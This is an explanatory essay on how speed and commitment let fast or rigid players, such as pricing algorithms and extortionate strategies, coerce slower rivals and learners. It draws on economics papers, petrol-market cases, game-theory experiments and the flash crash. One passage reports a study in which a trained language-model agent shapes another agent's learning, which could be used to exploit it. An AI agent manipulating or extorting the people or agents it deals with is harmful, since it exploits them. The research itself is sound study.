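Brown and MacKay illustrate the model with two firms that have no costs. Each sells 1 − 0.75 × (its own price) + 0.5 × (the other's price). If they formed a cartel, each would charge 2 and earn 1. The table gives the outcomes at the extremes of speed and commitment, with the fast firm's figure first.

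| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No speed advantage | Prices 1.00, 1.00; profits 0.75, 0.75 | Prices 1.14, 1.05; profits 0.76, 0.82 |
| Instant reaction | Prices 1.05, 1.14; profits 0.82, 0.76 | Prices 1.93, 2.15; profits 1.21, 0.76 |

With both speed and commitment, the fast firm charges 1.93 and the slow firm charges 2.15, which are 93% and 115% above the competitive level. If the fast firm's price were stuck at 1.93, the slow firm would charge 1.31 and earn 1.29. But the fast firm reacts before the slow firm can sell anything at that price. The slow firm's best alternative to 2.15 is 1.14. The fast firm would respond with 1.05, and the slow firm would earn 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15.

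The fast firm earns 61% more than under ordinary competition and 21% more than its share of a cartel's profits. The slow firm earns almost exactly what it would under ordinary competition. The slow firm's price exceeds the cartel price because the fast firm wants some of its rival's customers to switch. Brown and MacKay find that consumers can end up worse off than under full collusion.

### Why speed alone makes the slow firm the price leader

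Suppose the fast firm reacts instantly but can rewrite its rule every period. If the slow firm charges 2.15, the fast firm earns 1.44 by charging 1.38 but only 1.21 by charging the 1.93 it promised, so it would break its promise. The slow firm would then earn about 0.17, so it won't charge 2.15.

The slow firm knows that the fast firm will make the most profitable reply to any price it sets. It therefore sets its price at 1.14, which leaves it best off after that reply. The fast firm then charges 1.05. This makes the slow firm the price leader. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), an earlier paper by the same economists, analysed this case.

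In the deadline games of Calcagno and colleagues, the player who could revise less often got the outcome she preferred. The slow seller leads here too, but it earns less than the follower, 0.76 compared with 0.82. Commitment without speed reverses the roles. A firm tied to its price for a long time leads with a price of 1.14, and its more flexible rival undercuts it and earns more.

Speed or commitment alone raises prices by only 5% to 14%, but the two together roughly double them. As in the two-lag condition, a fast response restrains only the slow side. The slow firm makes no threats, so the fast firm has to be restrained by its commitment to its own rule.

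A program that rewrites its rule every time the rival changes its price therefore loses most of its power to coerce, however quickly it reacts. Providers of pricing software instead advertise that a seller can "set it and forget it". The commitment doesn't have to be long. When βγ = 0.5, a patient firm rewrites its rule at every second price change by its rival, on average. With instant reactions, the model then gives prices of about 1.50 and 1.75 and a profit of 1.13 for the fast firm.

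### How much speed is enough

α can't exceed 1, so the advantage from reacting faster soon runs out. The next table solves the same example for intermediate speeds with full commitment, for a slow firm that reprices once a week. Brown and MacKay plot these profits as curves, and the figures are calculated from their equations.

| α | Fast firm reacts after | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
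|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 days | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 days | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 days | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 17 hours | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 1.7 hours | 1.204 | 0.767 |
| 0.999 | 10 minutes | 1.208 | 0.762 |
| 1 | Instantly | 1.208 | 0.762 |

At an α of about 0.5, the fast firm already earns more than its cartel share of 1. If it reacts in a tenth of its rival's period, it gets about nine-tenths of the maximum gain from speed. Reacting in a thousandth of the period brings its earnings within 0.0004 of the maximum, so becoming a million times faster would add almost nothing.

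Brown and MacKay mention a software provider that sells a basic version, which updates prices every hour, and a premium version, which reacts within 90 seconds. Against a rival that reprices daily, the upgrade would raise α from 0.96 to 0.999 and the fast firm's profit in the example from about 1.19 to 1.21. Extra speed may be worth more against other fast sellers, and Brown and MacKay warn that firms could end up in an arms race.

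The slow firm earns most when the speed gap is modest. At α = 0.25 it earns 0.95, well above the 0.75 from simultaneous pricing, because prices have risen and it still keeps a good share of the gain. As α grows, the fast firm takes more of the gain. The slow firm would have to reprice every 20 minutes to bring α back down to 0.5 against a program that reacts in ten minutes.

The result holds under several changes to the model, though the prices differ. If the fast firm punishes by cutting its price to cost, it can push the slow firm's price even higher. If it instead matches the slow firm's price instantly, both firms charge the cartel price, with or without commitment across periods. A fast firm with full speed and commitment still raises prices to 18% above the competitive level when it faces ten slow rivals instead of one.

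A slow firm that cares about the future is harder to predict. Coercion remains an equilibrium, but the slow firm might also respond to how the fast firm behaved in the past, which allows the many equilibria of ordinary repeated games. The single outcome in the table depends on the slow firm being short-sighted and on the punishment Brown and MacKay assume.

### A rival that watches only its own profit

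The model so far assumes that the slow firm knows the fast firm's rule. Many sellers don't know their rivals' rules, and some hardly think about rivals at all. In an extension of the model, the slow firm sees only its own prices and profits. After each period, it checks whether its last price change raised or lowered its profit, then moves its price in the profitable direction. When both firms learn this way and price simultaneously, they settle at the competitive price of 1.00.

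The fast firm now follows a simpler rule and always charges a fixed fraction of the slow firm's price. With instant reactions, the best fraction is 12/13, or about 0.92. If the fast firm's price stayed fixed, the slow firm would lose 0.75 units of sales by raising its price by 1. Under this rule, the fast firm raises its price by 0.92 in response, and the slow firm regains 0.46 of those units. The slow firm loses only 0.29 units overall, so its customers appear much less sensitive to price than they are.

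The slow firm therefore keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73, while the fast firm charges 1.60. The fast firm earns 1.07 and the slow firm 0.87. The slow firm earns more than the 0.76 it gets when it knows the rule, but only because the fast firm now uses a gentler rule that punishes small deviations only a little.

In Brown and MacKay's simulations with α = 0.7, prices settle after about 20 periods, or roughly five months for a firm that reprices weekly. They can settle in fewer than ten periods on average if the slow firm adjusts its price in steps of a suitable size. Random changes in demand make the path more erratic, but on average prices still reach the same levels.

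Rules that set a price relative to a competitor's are common and can work badly when two sellers use them on each other. On Amazon, one bookseller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price reached nearly $24 million. Neither seller wanted this, but both were committed to their rules until someone noticed.

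Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, find in simulations that a seller facing a reinforcement-learning program often earns more with a simple fixed rule than with a learning program of its own. They attribute this to the effects of two learning programs experimenting at the same time, so the finding supports the value of commitment more than the value of speed.

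### When a marketplace decides who is fast

An online marketplace can limit how often sellers change their prices and which software they use. Brown and MacKay model a platform that chooses α and γ for one of two sellers. The platform values profits and, to some extent, consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay.

| Weight on consumers, with profits at 1 | Platform values both sellers' profits | Platform values only the fast seller's profits |
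|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | No speed advantage or commitment | No speed advantage or commitment |
| 0.5 | α = 0.23, γ = 0.71 | α = 1, γ of about 0.05 |
| 0 | α of about 0.8, full commitment | α = 1, full commitment |

A platform that cares only about total profits stops at an α of about 0.8, because beyond that point the slow seller loses more than the fast one gains. A platform that sells its own products doesn't have this reason to stop. Brown and MacKay cite the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Amazon. According to the Commission, Amazon has estimated that it can detect a price change on thousands of its most popular products within hours, almost anywhere on the internet. The Commission also says Amazon automatically reacts to other sellers' prices, including those on its own marketplace.

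This shows that a company can both control the timing of prices on its platform and be a fast seller there, which is the case where the model predicts the largest speed advantage. It doesn't show that Amazon uses a coercive rule.

### Coercion compared with reciprocity

Unlike reciprocity, coercion works even if the slow side doesn't care about future gains, because the slow side is punished in the same period it deviates. The prisoner's dilemma in the running example shows the difference, although Brown and MacKay don't analyse it. A short-sighted player always defects when the other side can respond only in the next period. But the fast side could be committed to cooperating at the start of each period, and to defecting for the rest of the period if the slow side defects.

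The slow side earns 6 by cooperating. By defecting, it earns 10 until the fast side reacts and 0 afterwards, or 10(1 − α) in total. It therefore cooperates if

α ≥ 0.4,

even if it puts no value at all on the future. A fast partner can in this way sustain cooperation with someone who would otherwise always cheat.

The same power lets the fast side take nearly all of the gains. If it reacts instantly, it can credibly commit to cooperating only 40% of the time and defecting the other 60%, provided the slow side always cooperates. The fast side then averages 8.4 and the slow side averages 0. The slow side would also get 0 by defecting, so a slightly more generous rule is enough to keep it cooperating.

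Pricing also affects a third party, the customers, who pay for the sellers' gains. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) point out that scholars have focused almost entirely on explicit and tacit collusion, and argue that algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets without either. If one firm can raise prices alone, evidence that it had no agreement with its rivals doesn't show that customers paid a competitive price.

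### Five online retailers

For their 2023 paper, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices from the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two retailers changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two only once a week, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices.

For the same products, the retailer that updated its prices daily also charged 10% more than the fastest retailer, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more. One would expect this if slow sellers act as price leaders and fast ones undercut them.

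The price gap would also fit coercion. In the numerical example, the slow firm's price is 9% above the fast firm's with speed alone and 11% above it with both speed and commitment, so the gap can't show which mechanism is at work. The comparison also doesn't show that speed caused the gap, because each retailer kept its own repricing schedule. A retailer with loyal customers, for example, could charge more and also have less reason to watch its rivals.

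To estimate the overall effect on prices, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' average prices and market shares, then simulated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. They estimate that the differences in pricing technology raise average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower consumer surplus by 4%. The simulation leaves out commitment over several periods, so these estimates measure the effect of price leadership and not of coercion.

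### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. Their main finding, quoted in Harrington (2024), is that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

Stations without competitors didn't gain, so the software probably didn't raise margins just by predicting demand better. The result for competing stations is also evidence against coercion, because a single fast station should be able to raise prices alone. It fits reciprocity better, because once every station can respond quickly, none gains much by undercutting the others. Brown and MacKay suggest that competing stations either colluded or both committed to pricing rules.

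However, the evidence against coercion isn't conclusive. Petrol prices can change several times a day, as Harrington notes, so a lone adopter may have had only a small speed advantage over its neighbours. It also may not have used the kind of rule that coercion requires.

### An Australian chain that lost sight of its rivals

In Melbourne, a legal settlement created a speed gap between firms that had been equally fast. The city's five main petrol chains shared their prices with each other every 15 or 30 minutes through a data company called Informed Sources. Australia's competition regulator took them to court in 2014, arguing that the sharing helped them coordinate. Under the settlement, the supermarket chain Coles left the service when its contract expired in April 2016.

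The regulator expected more competition, but Informed Sources immediately sent people to record prices at most of Coles's stations, usually once a day. The other four chains could therefore still follow Coles's prices, while Coles could no longer follow theirs nearly as closely.

In the 2023 working-paper version of *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025), Byrne, de Roos and colleagues estimate that margins over the wholesale price then rose by 5.9 cents per litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of around 50%. Coles also changed its prices much less often. In the first tenth of each price cycle, its stations cut prices 0.5 times on average, down from 1.7, while its rivals cut prices as often as before.

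Byrne and colleagues explain this as price leadership. Because Coles couldn't react quickly, its rivals could count on its price staying the same, so they had less reason to cut their own prices deeply. In their simple model, two identical firms set prices first simultaneously and then one after the other. The table compares the percentage changes implied by the model's formulas with the estimates for Melbourne.

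| | Slow firm in model | Coles | Fast firm in model | Coles's rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, weighted by sales | +50% | +51% | +25% | +12% to +52% |
| Market share | −25% | −33% | +25% | +45% on average |
| Profit | +13% | +4% | +56% | +38% to +77% |

The match is surprisingly good for such a simple model, but some of the estimates are uncertain. The market shares come from a survey of only 180 Melbourne respondents in 2015 and 165 in 2017, and the profits also depend on a model of where drivers buy petrol.

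The results fit a speed advantage without much commitment. The other chains kept undercutting Coles day by day, but in smaller steps. Under full coercion, they would have kept their prices above the level that earned them the most given Coles's price, as long as Coles charged what they wanted. The fast firms gained a lot and the slow one gained little, but this doesn't show how much commitment there was, because the model predicts that pattern with or without it.

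In Byrne and colleagues' model, a firm profits from making itself slow, but its rival gains four and a half times as much. Each chain would therefore rather wait for another to leave the service, which may explain why none had left voluntarily.

Firms can also choose to make their pricing software slow. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses how quickly firms want their algorithms to move towards the competitive price. An algorithm that cuts prices too fast wins customers but also makes the rival cut faster, which ends the period of high profits sooner. Firms may therefore prefer slow algorithms. Prices eventually reach the same level whether the algorithms are fast or slow, so a regulator who checks only the final prices would miss the harm done before then.

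### Could the petrol chains have been colluding?

The timing in Melbourne leaves some doubt about the cause. Coles's prices separated from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract expired. Byrne and colleagues suggest that it may have lost access to the data early, but they haven't seen the contract. Similar changes in Sydney suggest that the cause was national. Byrne and colleagues also show that models of collusion can produce the same predictions about prices, market shares and profits.

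*Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024), by the same team, examines how the chains coordinated their price increases. Petrol prices in Melbourne fall gradually until they are close to cost, and then all the chains raise them sharply. The first chain to raise its prices loses customers until the others follow. When all the chains can see each other's prices, one can go first and expect the rest to follow quickly.

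Removing one chain from the service doesn't stop coordinated price increases. The chain that can't see the others' prices can still raise its own first, because the others can see it do so. This is closer to reciprocity than to coercion, since each chain raises its price expecting the others to do the same. It explains why coordinated increases continued after the settlement, but not why margins grew. Price leadership can explain the higher margins, and the two mechanisms may have operated together.

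If two large chains can't readily see each other's prices, neither can raise its price first and count on the other to follow soon. The model predicts that prices will then stay low if going first is costly enough. No regulator has tested this in Melbourne, where only Coles had to leave.

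## When one side learns faster than the other

An agent that acts every second can still be the slower learner if it rarely revises its rule. In Brown and MacKay, a seller that watched its profits kept raising its price because its rival's fixed rule made that profitable. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who never revises her rule can lead a learning partner to cooperate even though the partner gets the smaller share of the gains.

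### How a fixed rule can extort a learner

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. In their example, each player earns 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. With an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner uses such a strategy to make her gain above 1 three times her partner's.

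Her chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. The last column compares that chance with what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Her gain minus three times his | Chance she cooperates next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
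| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change is the number in the second column divided by 26. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because her cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling. The second column therefore also averages zero, so her gain is three times his. Press and Dyson prove the same result with a longer argument that uses determinants.

If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating and both earn 1 per round. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. She averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 and he averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, as Press and Dyson report. He can't do better than 1.91 against this strategy, so if he cares only about his own score, he ends up cooperating every time.

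With the same factor in the running example, the extortioner scores 7.4 and her partner 2.5, instead of 6 each. As the factor grows, the scores approach 8.4 and 0, the split that an instantly reacting player could impose in the previous section. Her partner then gains almost nothing by cooperating, which limits how much the extortioner can demand.

Press and Dyson also simulated a partner who keeps making small changes that raise his score. With a factor of 5, all ten runs they plot ended with her scoring 3.94, her maximum, and him scoring 1.59. They didn't prove that every sequence of such changes ends this way.

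The partner can't avoid this result by remembering more of the past or by changing his strategy every round. It therefore also holds when he is much slower, because keeping one action for thousands of rounds is itself a strategy. After N rounds, her expected average gain is within 26/N points of three times his. At one round a second, that margin is 0.03 points after about 15 minutes.

A slow extortioner can use the same method, but she has to respond to the average result since her last move. If she responded only to the latest result, a fast partner could defect until just before she looked, then cooperate. Both extensions to unequal speeds are derived here rather than taken from the paper.

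A partner who realises that she could change her rule can also refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, though this lowers both their payoffs. His refusal achieves nothing if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". Software can commit to a fixed strategy more convincingly than a person can.

### People facing extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were Press and Dyson's, in units of ten cents, according to a reanalysis of the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated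 games*.

The strongly extortionate program had a factor of 3 and the mildly extortionate one a factor of 1.5. Two generous programs instead bore more of the shortfall when the pair earned less than the 30 cents each from mutual cooperation. The table compares, in cents per round, each program's actual earnings with what it would average in the long run if the person always cooperated.

| Program | If the person always cooperated | Actual |
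|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mildly extortionate | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mildly generous | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strongly generous | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extortioners beat their opponents. Students facing the strong extortioner earned about 13 cents a round, based on their average total pay. But students cooperated with extortioners just 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous programs. The strong extortioner earned 9 cents a round more than mutual defection would have paid, a third of the 27-cent gain it would have made with a fully cooperative partner.

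A student who resisted the strong extortioner by cooperating 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner 2.9 cents. Despite this loss, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

Hilbe and colleagues attribute this largely to a concern for fairness, and more than half the participants said that equality affected their decisions. Slow learning is a less likely explanation, because the generous programs were equally complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. Some of the resistance may have been ordinary reciprocity, because students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. The extortioners defected in the first round and never cooperated after a round in which the student had defected, so a student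 who waited for the program to cooperate first would never have seen it do so.

People seem to give in more when they know they face a machine and have time to learn. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity in longer games where participants knew they were playing a computer. After learning, people cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs finished with an average above the payoff from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's argument that resisting a fixed rule is pointless. It is also the more relevant experiment for someone who knowingly deals with an AI agent over a long period.

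Extortion between people depends on who has power. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people tried to extort each other but succeeded only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. Otherwise, cooperation broke down.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have their partners replaced. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. Those who didn't extort earned 22.1. A person's refusal to cooperate is a weak threat against an agent that can easily find another customer.

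### When slow learning gets the larger share

An extortioner who never adapts is an extreme case of a slow learner. When both sides learn, the slower one ends up as the leader. According to *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), this happens because the slow learner seems to stand still from the fast learner's point of view, and the fast learner seems to have already settled on its best reply whenever the slow one adjusts.

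*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) applies this to companies whose models classify people who try to influence the result. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers then do best by writing emails that will get past the filter after it has been retrained on them. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logging back on.

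Leading isn't always an advantage. In the previous section's pricing example without commitment, the slow firm led and earned less than its follower. In one standard prediction task, Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides prefer the people to lead and the company to follow.

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, ask which of two cooperating species gets more of the benefit. They find that the slower-evolving one often does, because slow evolution ties its hands and lets it commit to threats. The name is a play on the Red Queen effect, in which a species has to evolve quickly to keep up with its rivals. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, set out the payoffs, given here with the slow side's first:

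| | Fast side generous | Fast side selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Slow side selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Slow side generous | k, k | 1, 2 |

Each species has selfish and generous members, and whichever type earns more becomes more common. Two generous members earn k each when they meet, while a selfish member earns 2 from meeting a generous one. If both species start out mostly selfish, each would do better by becoming generous. The fast species becomes generous first, and the slow one, still mostly selfish, earns 2. If both start out mostly generous, the fast species becomes selfish first and earns 2.

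The slow side therefore does better overall when k is above 1, because more starting points then push both sides towards generosity. If one side adapts vastly faster than the other, the slow side gets its preferred outcome from a share of starting points equal to 1/(3 − k), a formula derived from the model.

| k | Both sides first become more generous | Both sides first become more selfish | Slow side gets its way |
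|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 36% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 11% | 67% |

From the remaining starting points, the outcome doesn't depend on speed. The table gives all starting points equal weight, but selfish ones may be more common. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains that each species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most of its members will come from such places. When populations of the two species from these places meet, both are selfish, which favours the slow side.

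Veller and colleagues find that the advantage may not last. In small populations, rare mutations eventually move the pair from one outcome to the other. Over the long run, shorter generations or more frequent mutations give neither side an advantage in these games. The advantage depends instead on the size of each population and how strongly natural selection acts on it, and both factors have the opposite effect from the one they have in the short run. In large populations under strong selection, the long-run effects may take so long to appear that they don't matter.

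Veller and colleagues find that the side that adapts faster has the advantage when one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the guard and the burglar. For mutually beneficial relationships, *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) shows that rewards for cooperating, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can move the advantage from one side to the other.

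*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) finds a similar effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where there is a constant temptation to cheat that Bergstrom and Lachmann's game lacks. Each side chooses how much to help. Suppose a side that helps fully loses 1 and the other side gains 4. If the slow side returns just over a quarter of whatever help it receives, the fast side still gains slightly by helping more, so it learns to help fully. The slow side then earns almost 3.75, compared with 3 if both helped fully, and the fast side earns barely more than 0.

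In Frean and Abraham's simulations of 100 hosts, the microbes living inside them went through 25 generations each time a single host was replaced. The microbes became almost unconditionally cooperative and earned less than a tenth of what the hosts did. This happened only when each host responded to every microbe individually. When hosts responded only to the average, both sides soon stopped cooperating. The microbes also couldn't leave their hosts, and Frean and Abraham expect less one-sided results when microbes can leave.

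When a person deals with an agent, adapting slowly is therefore most advantageous when both gain from a deal, the slow side starts out demanding, and the fast side considers only its own results and has no other partner to turn to. Adapting quickly is an advantage when the slow side starts out generous or when the two have nothing to gain from each other.

### What a planner can gain from a learner's rule

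An opponent who knows how a program learns can use that knowledge to plan its own moves. Many learning programs use a no-regret rule, which ensures that, over a long game, the program could not have earned noticeably more per round by repeating any single action against the same opposing moves.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a planner can earn against such a learner. Under mild conditions, it can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner make its best reply. Against some common rules it can earn more. Their example, with a small number filled in, gives the planner's payoff first:

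| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the planner chooses Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the planner loses 2. Otherwise, the planner can't average more than 0.

Now suppose the learner nearly always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. After the first 500 rounds, always playing Left would have earned the learner 5, Right 0 and Middle −500. Left falls behind Right after about five rounds of Bottom, while Middle needs all 500 to catch up with Right. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half. The planner earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

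The learner has almost no regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned more than 0 overall. But it would have gained about 495 points by playing Middle each time it played Right. A no-swap-regret rule prevents large missed gains of this kind, and Deng and colleagues prove that it limits the planner to the Stackelberg value. An ordinary no-regret rule is enough if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

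Popular rules such as Multiplicative Weights don't protect the learner from manipulation, as *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) notes. In some games, both sides gain if the learner can be manipulated. Still, no-swap-regret rules are a strong default. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), no other rule does better against every possible planner, and every no-regret rule that can't be manipulated is a no-swap-regret rule.

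In the prisoner's dilemma, even an ordinary no-regret rule stops extortion, but it also stops cooperation. Each time the learner cooperates in the running example, it earns 4 less than it would have by defecting against the same move. To avoid regret, it must defect almost every time, and the other side can then earn no more than 0. Press and Dyson's learner behaves differently because it compares the long-run results of whole strategies, which include the extortioner's responses. This comparison follows from the definitions of the two learners.

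The guarantees also apply only over many rounds. A program that makes one decision a second reaches 1,000 rounds in 17 minutes, but a person who makes one decision a day needs almost three years.

### Agents that shape how others learn

In opponent shaping, an agent anticipates how its partner learns and steers that learning. Some of Press and Dyson's strategies would suit this purpose because they set the partner's score directly. With their payoffs, a player can hold her partner's average score at 2 per round, whatever he does, by cooperating with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after she cooperates and he defects, 1/2 after she defects and he cooperates, and 1/4 after mutual defection.

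Similar strategies can set his score anywhere from 1 to 3. She could reward any habit she likes, such as a pattern in his last 1,000 moves, by raising or lowering his score. She has to change it slowly because his behaviour only becomes clear over many rounds.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) is the first study of shaping between language-model agents. The researchers let two agents learn by playing repeated games with each other, then trained one as a shaper with a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper influenced its partner's learning through play alone. The researchers point out that an agent could use this ability to exploit others or to encourage cooperation. The study tested only language models in simple games, so it doesn't show that an agent could shape a person the same way.

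Learners are harder to protect from manipulation when one planner faces many of them. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace owner who knows far more than the sellers on its platform. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule, the owner may gain by manipulating them as a group. Collina and colleagues construct rules that prevent this if all the sellers follow them, but the rules require finding a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that no efficient alternative exists unless Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently.

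The sellers could avoid the problem by basing their choices on shared random numbers that the owner can't see, which would make them act like a single learner. But competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

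## What high-speed trading shows about slower traders

Reciprocity requires people to recognise whoever took advantage of them and treat that party differently next time. Traders on a modern stock or futures exchange usually can't do either. A computer lists everyone's offers to buy and sell in an order book and matches them by price, then by time of arrival, regardless of who sent them. Dealers who trade bonds or currencies directly with each other and with clients know who is on the other side and can refuse to trade. Order books can therefore show what happens to a slow trader who has no chance to respond, but testing whether reciprocity survives a speed gap requires dealer markets.

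### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The chronology below is from MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which summarises the investigation by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

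| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
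| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon starts to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

Traders were already nervous about European government debt, and offers to buy E-mini contracts had shrunk by 55% since the morning. The fund company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes. High-frequency traders bought from the program and soon sold again, often to each other. For every 100 contracts they traded among themselves, the program could sell another nine in the next minute, so its sales set off trading that made it sell faster.

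In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. While the price fell, the link between their trades and price movements didn't change significantly from the previous days, but the slower intermediaries changed their behaviour.

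The crash wasn't a case of failed reciprocity, because the fast and slow traders had no bargain to break. The high-frequency traders had never made a habit of supporting the market. Nobody in the E-mini market has a duty to keep buying, and the exchange doesn't reveal who is behind an order.

Slower buyers do seem to have lacked a chance to respond. The regulators suggest prices moved so fast that long-term buyers were unable or unwilling to step in. During the five-second halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but not trade. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. One halt can't prove that the extra time made the difference, because the exchange also restarted trading with an auction, which may have helped by itself.

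A five-second halt gives a person very little time to decide whether to buy in a crash, so programs may have placed many of the new orders. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee that reviewed the events thought the halt had worked well but could be too short after major news.

In the market for individual shares, people needed much longer. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices fell sharply. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much their firm had lost and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some firms returned with worse prices and others withdrew completely. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

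Each firm that paused trading protected itself but left the others with fewer trading partners. The five-second halt avoided this problem by stopping all E-mini trading at once. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator, third parties that could identify both sides of each trade, later cancelled over 20,000 share trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

### Races to trade on an old price

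Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders regularly bought just before prices rose. On the three days before the crash, they placed 34% of the orders that accepted the lowest price on offer. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before that price went up and 15% in the first 100 afterwards.

This pattern fits a practice called sniping. Someone who offers to sell shares at £10 is committed to that price until they cancel the offer. If news makes the shares worth £10.01, the fastest trader can buy at £10 before the seller reacts, just as the burglar in the earlier example beat the guard.

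Ordinary market data record only the winner of such a race, because losing orders never change the order book. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds and never more than 500.

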